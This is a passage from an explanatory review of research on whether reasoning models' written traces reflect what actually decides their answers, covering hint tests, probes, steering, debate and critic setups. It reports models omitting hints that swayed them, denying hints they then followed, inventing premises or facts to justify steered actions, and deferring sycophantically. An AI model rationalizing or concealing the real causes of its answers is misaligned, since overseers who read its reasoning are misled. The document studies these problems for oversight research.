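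Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations tend to appear in a trace when the model's answer is still uncertain, so at least some of them are genuine. Boppana and colleagues picked out the MMLU traces in which the probe stayed at least 90 percent confident throughout, which made up about 41 percent of the total for DeepSeek-R1. These events occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in those traces and 4.5 times per 100 steps in the others. However, they don't reliably mark the moment when the answer changes. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write a reconsideration after the probe's prediction had shifted, while gpt-oss-120b tended to write one before.

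A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests this by removing the part of the activations associated with the answer. Depending on the model and task, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23, 38 or 55 percent of cases, so the models were evidently using at least some of what the researchers removed.

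Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dated the answer to a single sentence. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the change that the sentence produced is:

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence that changes the model's confidence the most. Suppose confidence is 0.30 before the trace and 0.32, 0.35, 0.93 and 0.94 after the first four sentences. The third sentence is the boundary because it raises confidence the most, by 0.58. The shifts were similarly abrupt in real traces from gpt-oss-20b, where the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest.

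The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of its trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. After that point, gpt-oss-20b often hedged and rechecked, but its answer hardly ever changed. To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers on one side of the boundary in traces on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of cases when they altered the later numbers, and in 61 percent when they altered the earlier ones. Keeping the same answer was somewhat easier when the later numbers were altered, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning. When the earlier numbers were altered, it had only the altered reasoning to work from.

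Scalena and colleagues excluded every question the model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace, so their boundaries can't be compared directly with the MMLU results, where the answer was often available from the start. Forcing a model to answer may also make it commit to something it would otherwise have revised. Both teams studied models with publicly available weights, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed commercial models.

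The point at which a model settles on an answer also depends on how "settled" is defined. In arithmetic tests, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only once the model gives the correct answer whenever it is forced to answer from then on. By this stricter standard, models settled near the end of the trace, even on problems they could sometimes answer correctly at the start. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also distinguishes when a preference becomes stable from when the answer appears in the text, and both from whether the answer is right.

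A model can settle early on a wrong answer, and further reasoning may not correct it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors Qwen2.5-VL-7B made after reasoning about multiple-choice questions on images. In about a third of these errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning trace and ranked it first at every later check.

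## Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that decided its answer

A model's reasoning trace may include or omit the factor that decided its answer, whether the model settled on that answer early or worked toward it line by line. To test which is the case, researchers adapt Nisbett and Wilson's method by changing one detail and checking whether it appears in the trace.

### The hint test

The detail is usually a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The test has four steps:

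1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. The researchers ask again and add a hint that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

disclosure rate = switches with a trace that acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option

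*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues either gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or suggested an answer in the prompt. The models' answers shifted toward the pattern or the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention the influence.

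Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The written hints produced 10,276 switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 7,161 of these (70 percent). Young also used a looser method, which counted any trace containing certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and had three other models judge the rest. The table shows the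 disclosure rates for seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second. The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion, with disclosure rates of 54 and 97 percent. A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a judge who asks whether the answer depended on the hint does not.

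DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was nearly twice as high as in the earlier study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the developer may have updated the model between the studies. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

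Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. By the first method, models disclosed 79 percent of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 36 percent of hints that attributed the option to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Models may comment on a hint mainly when something about it looks wrong.

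An overseer who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count, about 88 percent of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 29 percent of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, 93 percent of traces and 0 percent of final answers did. Young thinks models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them to select one option, which gave them little reason to explain their choice.

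Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that faithfulness tests often rely on a single run, even though a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Young's data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When Young only moved the target option to first place, the models switched to it in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If chance alone produced that many switches, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 that followed the earlier-conversation hint, and a trace that omitted the hint in those cases would be accurate.

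### Leaving out a cause or stating a false one

A trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test fails to distinguish the two. An answer results from a vast number of calculations spread across the model, so any account short enough to read must omit most of them. Suppose a model picks copper as the best conductor partly because it knows about metals and partly because a professor recommended copper. A trace that gives only the first reason reports a real cause and omits another.

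Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models. When these models switched answers, their traces left out the hint at least 80 percent of the time. The researchers then checked whether the traces that failed the test had contributed to the answer. One check replaces the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changes. The other retrains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and then asks the question again. With Llama 3.2 3B, the first check changed the answer for up to 60 percent of the failed traces, depending on the hint. The second found an influential step in at least half of the failed traces that the researchers could test this way.

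They also generated 128 traces per question to check whether a model that omits the hint once will mention it on another attempt. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

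The figure of 90 percent sounds more reassuring than it is. If a model has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint in any one trace, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 traces is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ = 89%

An overseer who reads one trace would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time.

A hint can also influence a model's answer through a reasoning trace that never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion may lead a model to write down reasons for C, and those reasons may then lead it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of the hints' influence passed through the text in this way. The written reasons are then causes of the answer, just as a shopper may choose the last pair of stockings because of comparisons that depended on how the table was laid out.

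This answers the objection that the trace is made up, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model copied from an answer key, because an omission can mislead them as much as a false statement. Some traces also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave the hinted answer.

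### Changing the decision before the trace begins

Researchers using the hint test infer causes by comparing a model's inputs with its outputs. They can also intervene inside the model. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with decisions about whether to use a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. They studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

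They first trained a probe to predict whether the model would use a tool, based on its activations before it had written any of its trace. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with tool use above a random case without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The probe's early predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the trace more than 80 percent of the time.

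To test whether the activations helped cause the decision, the researchers changed them, a technique called steering. They took the average activation before traces that led to tool use (μ₊) and before traces that didn't (μ₋), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

new activation = old activation + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward using a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. The table shows the results with the strongest steering, and each figure is based on 100 requests.

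| Model | Requests | Stopped using a tool | Started using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. With reasoning switched off, the original steering reversed only 18 to 29 percent of its decisions. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so a longer trace gave them more opportunities to influence it.

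In the traces, the model often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, reasoned that the user might want the volume function anyway, and set the volume to 100. Like P.S., who explained his choice of the shovel by mentioning the chicken shed, the model gave a reason for its action that omitted the actual cause, which the experimenters knew.

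Two other models sorted the steered traces by how they differed from the originals, and the researchers counted only the cases on which both agreed. When steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on When2Call, the model invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to justify it in 53 of 58 traces. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering stopped a model from using a tool, the model rarely invented anything and more often hesitated at length. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model hesitated and then decided not to search because the user hadn't named the state. A model needs some justification for using a tool that doesn't fit the request, but doubts are enough for it to avoid using one.

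*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes similar experiments on five ordinary language models that reasoned step by step when asked. On three of four tasks, a probe could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 in almost every case. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering toward the opposite answer reversed more answers than equally strong steering in a random direction, though random steering also reversed some.

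When steering led to a wrong answer, some traces invented a premise to support it. One model, asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. Other traces stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, and some contained both faults. A reader can notice a conclusion that doesn't follow just by reading carefully, but needs outside knowledge to catch an invented premise.

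In those traces where the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them, the written argument can't have produced the answer. But the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so they may have pushed it toward certain words at the end without changing any earlier decision. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tested.

### Whether the trace still matters

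A probe that predicts the answer in advance may be detecting a preference that the model could still abandon, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning trace has no effect on the answer. In the tool experiments, the early verdict differed from the late one in up to a fifth of cases, and the trace may have changed the decision in those cases.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* contains better evidence that a trace can override an early answer. On the task of spotting anachronisms, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with AUCs of 0.988 or higher. Removing the reasoning changed few answers, but replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of every model's answers.

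Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure how much a model needs its trace by comparing two probabilities. One (p) is the probability that the model gives its answer after the trace, and the other (q) is the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason:

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

Necessity is 0.91 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and zero when both are 0.9. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts that already contained the answer, so the reasoning could only justify that answer.

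A low score means the model could have reached its answer without the trace. It may still have used the trace, just as someone who can add two numbers mentally may add them on paper and copy the result. The trace can also be incomplete when the score is high, since a model may need every line of its algebra and still leave out the hint that made it choose one method over another.

### Detecting rationalization from the inside

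If a model gives the hinted answer and its trace doesn't mention the hint, a reader can't easily tell whether the hint changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call a case "motivated" if the model would have answered differently without the hint and "aligned" if it would have given the same answer anyway. The two kinds of trace can look the same because both argue for the same option without mentioning the hint.

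Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B to distinguish answers that depended on a hint from those the model would have given anyway, excluding traces that mentioned the hint. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 nano each complete trace, told it how the hint worked, and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without it. A probe that read the activations at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama. A probe that read them before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the whole trace.

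It is harder to predict before the trace begins whether a model will follow the hint at all, because some models will resist it. The probes' AUCs on this task were between 0.65 and 0.82, so they would raise many false alarms or miss many cases. The probes might still be useful for choosing which traces to examine more closely.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. In one test with Qwen, where the hint was an expert's opinion, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the trace, fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing by the middle, and was 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint may also have influenced the middle of the trace in a form that this probe could not detect.

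The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of labeled examples with the same kinds of hint, while GPT-5 nano, a small model, had only a description. Mirtaheri and Belkin have not tested whether the probes work on subtler influences or outside multiple-choice questions. An overseer who doesn't know what might be biasing a model would have no labeled examples to train a probe on.

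### Explaining a choice after the fact

In all these tests, the model writes its reasoning before it answers. Explanations given after an answer raise a further problem, which Wu studied by adapting the choice-blindness experiment to AI feedback. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Wu had 50 people each make 20 such judgments and explain some of them. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen.

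People noticed 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this person praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Other reasons people gave for swapped answers still matched their original choice, which suggests that some people remembered their reasons without noticing the swap.

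The page showed only one answer, so people couldn't compare the two again, and they had little reason to care about either. Still, they justified the opposite judgment as readily as their own, so a developer can't verify a judgment by asking for a written justification. The experiment doesn't show that people's judgments are wrong, because ordinary feedback work doesn't involve swaps.

Wu then asked 15 language models to choose between two answers and told them, in a friendly follow-up, that they had chosen the other one. The models could still see their original choice and the reasons they had given for it. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. When the original reply contained only the choice, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to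 52 percent. Six models still almost always objected.

Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the statement with their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves. The models may instead have deferred to the user, since their choice was still visible without the reasons. They were clearly inclined to defer, switching in a median of 91 percent of cases when the follow-up described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider.

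Models can also describe a choice they never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and can't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When asked later what they had chosen, the models named different options in different runs. If the conversation stated beforehand that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 percent.

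Shkolnikov also let the models pick an option at random and added that pick to the conversation. The models kept the pick in about 99 percent of cases, and their explanations supported whichever option had come up. These explanations can't have described what caused the pick, because it was made by chance. When the conversation supplied both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason.

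An arbitrary pick is an extreme case because there is no good reason for it. When a model recommends a treatment, features of the patient may have influenced the recommendation, and a later explanation could name them correctly. But the experiment shows that a model can give an explanation that fits its choice even when there was no good reason for it, so the fit is not evidence that the explanation is true.

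### Whether explanations predict what a model will do

Tests that use hints may understate how faithful a model's stated reasons are in ordinary use, since few users tell a model what the answer key says. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that the test works only on models that change their answers because of hints, and that the most advanced models do this less and less. Hints still work on some recent models, however. The 12 models Young tested switched their answers in about a third of the runs with a written hint.

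Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models systematically favored "yes" or "no" and wrote reasoning that justified their answers.

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and cite the patient's age. A reader who knows this should be better at predicting its verdict on a similar patient who is younger. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about health, income, business or moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the verdict on the second case, with and without the explanation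 of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they close 9 of the remaining 30 percentage points, a gain of 30 percent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read traces instead of explanations written for users.

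An explanation might help because it is sensible, even if it contains no information about the model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
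|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the gain, so any capable model that sees the question and the answer can provide most of what makes the explanations useful. People who chose between rental homes had a much larger advantage over their observers, although that study measured accuracy differently.

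Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful, with an average gain of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predictions about diabetes.

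Some of these failures reflect inconsistency rather than false explanations, because a model whose answers to the same question vary can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 78 percent, compared with the 36 percent measured. An explanation also scores well on the test if it matches the model's later behavior, whether or not the stated reason caused the first answer. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations are as informative when a model has one.

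## Whether argument with others corrects what solitary reasoning does not

People who reconsider an answer alone mostly keep it, and so do reasoning models. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory predicts that people will do much better when someone who disagrees can challenge their reasons. Experiments on groups support this prediction for problems whose answers can be proved. Models benefit less reliably from arguing with one another, partly because they tend to make the same mistakes.

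### The card puzzle in groups

Groups solve Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, far more often than individuals do. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil compared students who worked on it alone with students who discussed it in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives the success rates as 10 to 20 percent alone and 70 to 80 percent in groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, such as a rise from 9 to 50 percent in one by Maciejovsky and Budescu.

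A group has an advantage even before anyone speaks, because it is more likely than a single person to include someone who can solve the problem. If 15 percent of people can solve it alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ = 56%

This could explain much of the improvement, but only if the one person who is right persuades the other four, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". It can't explain all of the improvement, because some groups find an answer that no member had beforehand. *Reasoning as a social competence* also reports that groups sometimes do better than any of their members.

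### Arguments or confidence

The person with the right answer might persuade the others with a good argument or just by sounding sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier separated the two by using printed arguments, so that students couldn't hear how sure the other person sounded. They gave 42 students in Paris the three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, then showed them an argument for a different answer, which another student had given earlier. In 40 cases, a student who was wrong read an argument for the right answer, and 18 of those times (45 percent) the student switched to it. No student switched in the 35 cases where a student who was right read an argument for the intuitive wrong answer.

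The researchers used a harder puzzle to measure the effect of confidence. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

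Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 percent) switched after reading this argument, and 62 of them could then explain the solution correctly. Confident people were no harder to persuade, since 42 percent of those who had been more confident than average in their wrong answer switched, compared with 36 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In a further test, people were asked whether a married person is looking at another married person, which really can't be determined. The same argument now supported a wrong answer, and only one of 26 people who had been right accepted it.

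One printed argument left more than half of the people unconvinced. Discussion worked better, probably because people could object and get a reply. When 87 Swiss students tried the puzzle about Linda alone, 22 percent solved it. After they discussed it in groups of three to five, 63 percent had the right answer. Eleven of the 22 groups included someone who had already solved it, and all 11 adopted that person's answer, even though someone else was the most confident member in four of them. Three more groups found the answer although no member had solved it alone. Trouche, Sander and Mercier left out one group that rejected a solver's answer because its members argued that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

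The students then worked alone on two new problems, one with the same logic and one where "cannot be determined" was the correct answer. Thirty-nine percent got both right, which means many students had understood the argument rather than just gone along with the group.

### When the group goes wrong

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis worked out when a group can be expected to adopt a correct answer that one member has found. The members must share a system of rules, such as arithmetic, that lets them demonstrate the answer. Those who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognize a correct solution, and the member who can must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The bat-and-ball problem easily meets these conditions, since anyone can check the answer with simple arithmetic.

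A puzzle that Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave to 10-year-olds meets them less well. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is:

(70 − 60) + (90 − 80) = €20

Many children say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for looks like a loss that cancels the first profit. Of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer, 8 adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 for two other arithmetic puzzles. In four of the 13 groups, the children with the right answer were not the most confident side, and only one of these four groups adopted it. The researchers suggest that these children could do the sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer.

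A partner's confidence has swayed adults too. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that the only person in a group with the right answer may never mention it if they feel unsure. On multiple-choice tests, some of these people may have reached the right answer by guessing, which would leave them with no argument to offer.

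Many political and moral questions have no answer that one member of a group can demonstrate to the rest. If the members already lean the same way, they mostly give each other new arguments for that side, and nobody has a reason to look for flaws. The group's average opinion usually becomes more extreme after discussion. This effect, called group polarization, fits the argumentative theory. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and Americans, whom they mostly didn't. Afterward, the students had a higher opinion of de Gaulle and a lower one of Americans.

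### A model and its own earlier answer

Experimenters can make a model forget its first answer, which they can't do with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to test how strongly models stick to their earlier answers. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and let it choose again. In half of the cases Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

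Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random. To test whether Gemma kept the visible answer more often because the answer was its own, the researchers told Gemma that it had come from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden.

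The evidence would justify the opposite, because another model's answer is new information, whereas Gemma could work out its own earlier answer again.

The result resembles selective laziness, people's tendency to judge their own arguments less critically. But the people in that experiment had an argument to assess, whereas Gemma saw only a letter, with no reasons to criticize. The causes may also differ. The researchers attributed selective laziness to people's agreement with the conclusion, not to their having written the argument. Gemma had chosen the displayed answer in both versions of the test, and changing only the stated author made it more willing to give that answer up.

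Gemma also gave in too easily when it met disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds should fall from 4 to 1 to:

4 × 0.30/0.70 = 1.7, or 63 percent

The model should therefore keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched in this situation unless it had been at least 96 percent sure. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if it had been less than 77 percent sure. On average, disagreement reduced its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement raised it by about the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models on people's approval may make them too deferential.

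They found the same attachment in GPT-4o and o1-preview. These models are old, but labels saying who wrote a text also affect newer models' judgments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested gave higher marks to texts labeled as their own than to texts labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their marks for "their own" texts, GPT-5.5 lowered its marks for "other" texts, and six models did both. After excluding two judges that could barely tell good texts from bad, the researchers found little sign that the models favored their own writing when it was unlabeled. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly found that models rate their own output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model. Removing the author's name before asking a model to judge a text is therefore an easy precaution.

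Models also overlook mistakes in their own writing that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) puts this blind spot at an average of 62.8 percent on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction. On school mathematics problems, models wrote nearly three times as many phrases that signal a correction when an error came from outside as when it appeared in their own output. Models were more likely to fix their own errors when made to continue with "But" or "However", so they often had the knowledge they needed. The paper attributes the blind spot to training data that contains few examples of writers correcting themselves, an explanation that doesn't involve wanting to win an argument.

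### Models in debate

Pecher tested whether models gain from arguing in the way the theory says people do. In the main experiment, four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each model then criticized the answers of the other three, with instructions to look for flaws, and revised its own answers in light of the criticism it had received. This went on for four rounds. For q questions, n models and r rounds, a debate takes this many prompts:

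qn + rqn² = 100 × 4 + 4 × 100 × 4² = 6,800

Asking each model every question once takes only 400.

The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. This did not happen when Pecher replaced the criticism with irrelevant text or when each model revised its answers alone. Pecher looked more closely at ten randomly chosen questions. Over the four rounds, the three smaller models gave 21 more right answers to these questions in the debate than when revising alone, while the largest, Mistral Large, gave 7 fewer. Mistral Large had no stronger critic to learn from, and weaker ones could still mislead it.

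Groups of four identical models did not improve at any model size, and groups of small or medium-sized models got slightly worse. Pecher takes this as strong support for the argumentative theory, which requires people to start from different views. But other theories predict the same result, because identical models mostly make the same errors and so can do little to correct one another, by argument or any other means. A group of four different small models also tended to get worse, so variety alone was not enough.

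The debates failed in some familiar ways. A majority that agreed on a wrong answer often talked a model out of the correct one. The models made no progress on questions that depend on memory, such as the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in *Snow White*, because none could demonstrate an answer to the others. A few debates failed in a way that has no obvious human equivalent, when a Qwen model gradually convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen model, although the transcript clearly showed otherwise.

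In a final test, eight critics of various sizes criticized one model at a time. The table shows the average percentage of right answers.

| Model | Before criticism | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 12B | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 10.3 | 22.3 |

Pecher argues that the later score is a better measure of how well a model reasons, which would put the smallest Gemma ahead of the largest. But several of the critics were much stronger than Gemma 3 4B, which could have improved a lot by adopting the answer most of them favored. Pecher never let the models see each other's answers without the arguments, so we can't tell whether they were persuaded or just copied. The experiments were also too small for Pecher to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

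Copying can raise accuracy without any argument. If three models are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right in:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of cases

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) reviews research finding that majority voting accounts for most of the gains that earlier studies had credited to debate. One study it cites describes a model's belief during a debate as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, another round may raise or lower that figure, but on average it stays at 0.6. Models also tend to become more confident from round to round whether or not they are right. Giovannelli and Kent conclude that debate is more useful for questions where any position can be defeated by a better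 argument, although on such questions it is harder to tell whether debate has helped.

### A separate critic

A simpler arrangement is to have one model write something and another review it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude in the conversation where it had written the work, Claude in a new conversation, and three models from other developers.

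Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that were real) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude scored 28.6 percent in a new conversation and 27.1 percent in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. The strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, did not score significantly better than Claude in a new conversation, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. In earlier work by Song, asking the same model for a second round of review produced 62 percent more false alarms without finding more of the errors.

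When Song combined two reviews by Claude in new conversations, they found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. The two models caught partly different errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so at least part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model.

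### Errors that author and critic share

A second critic helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If each critic misses a share m of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

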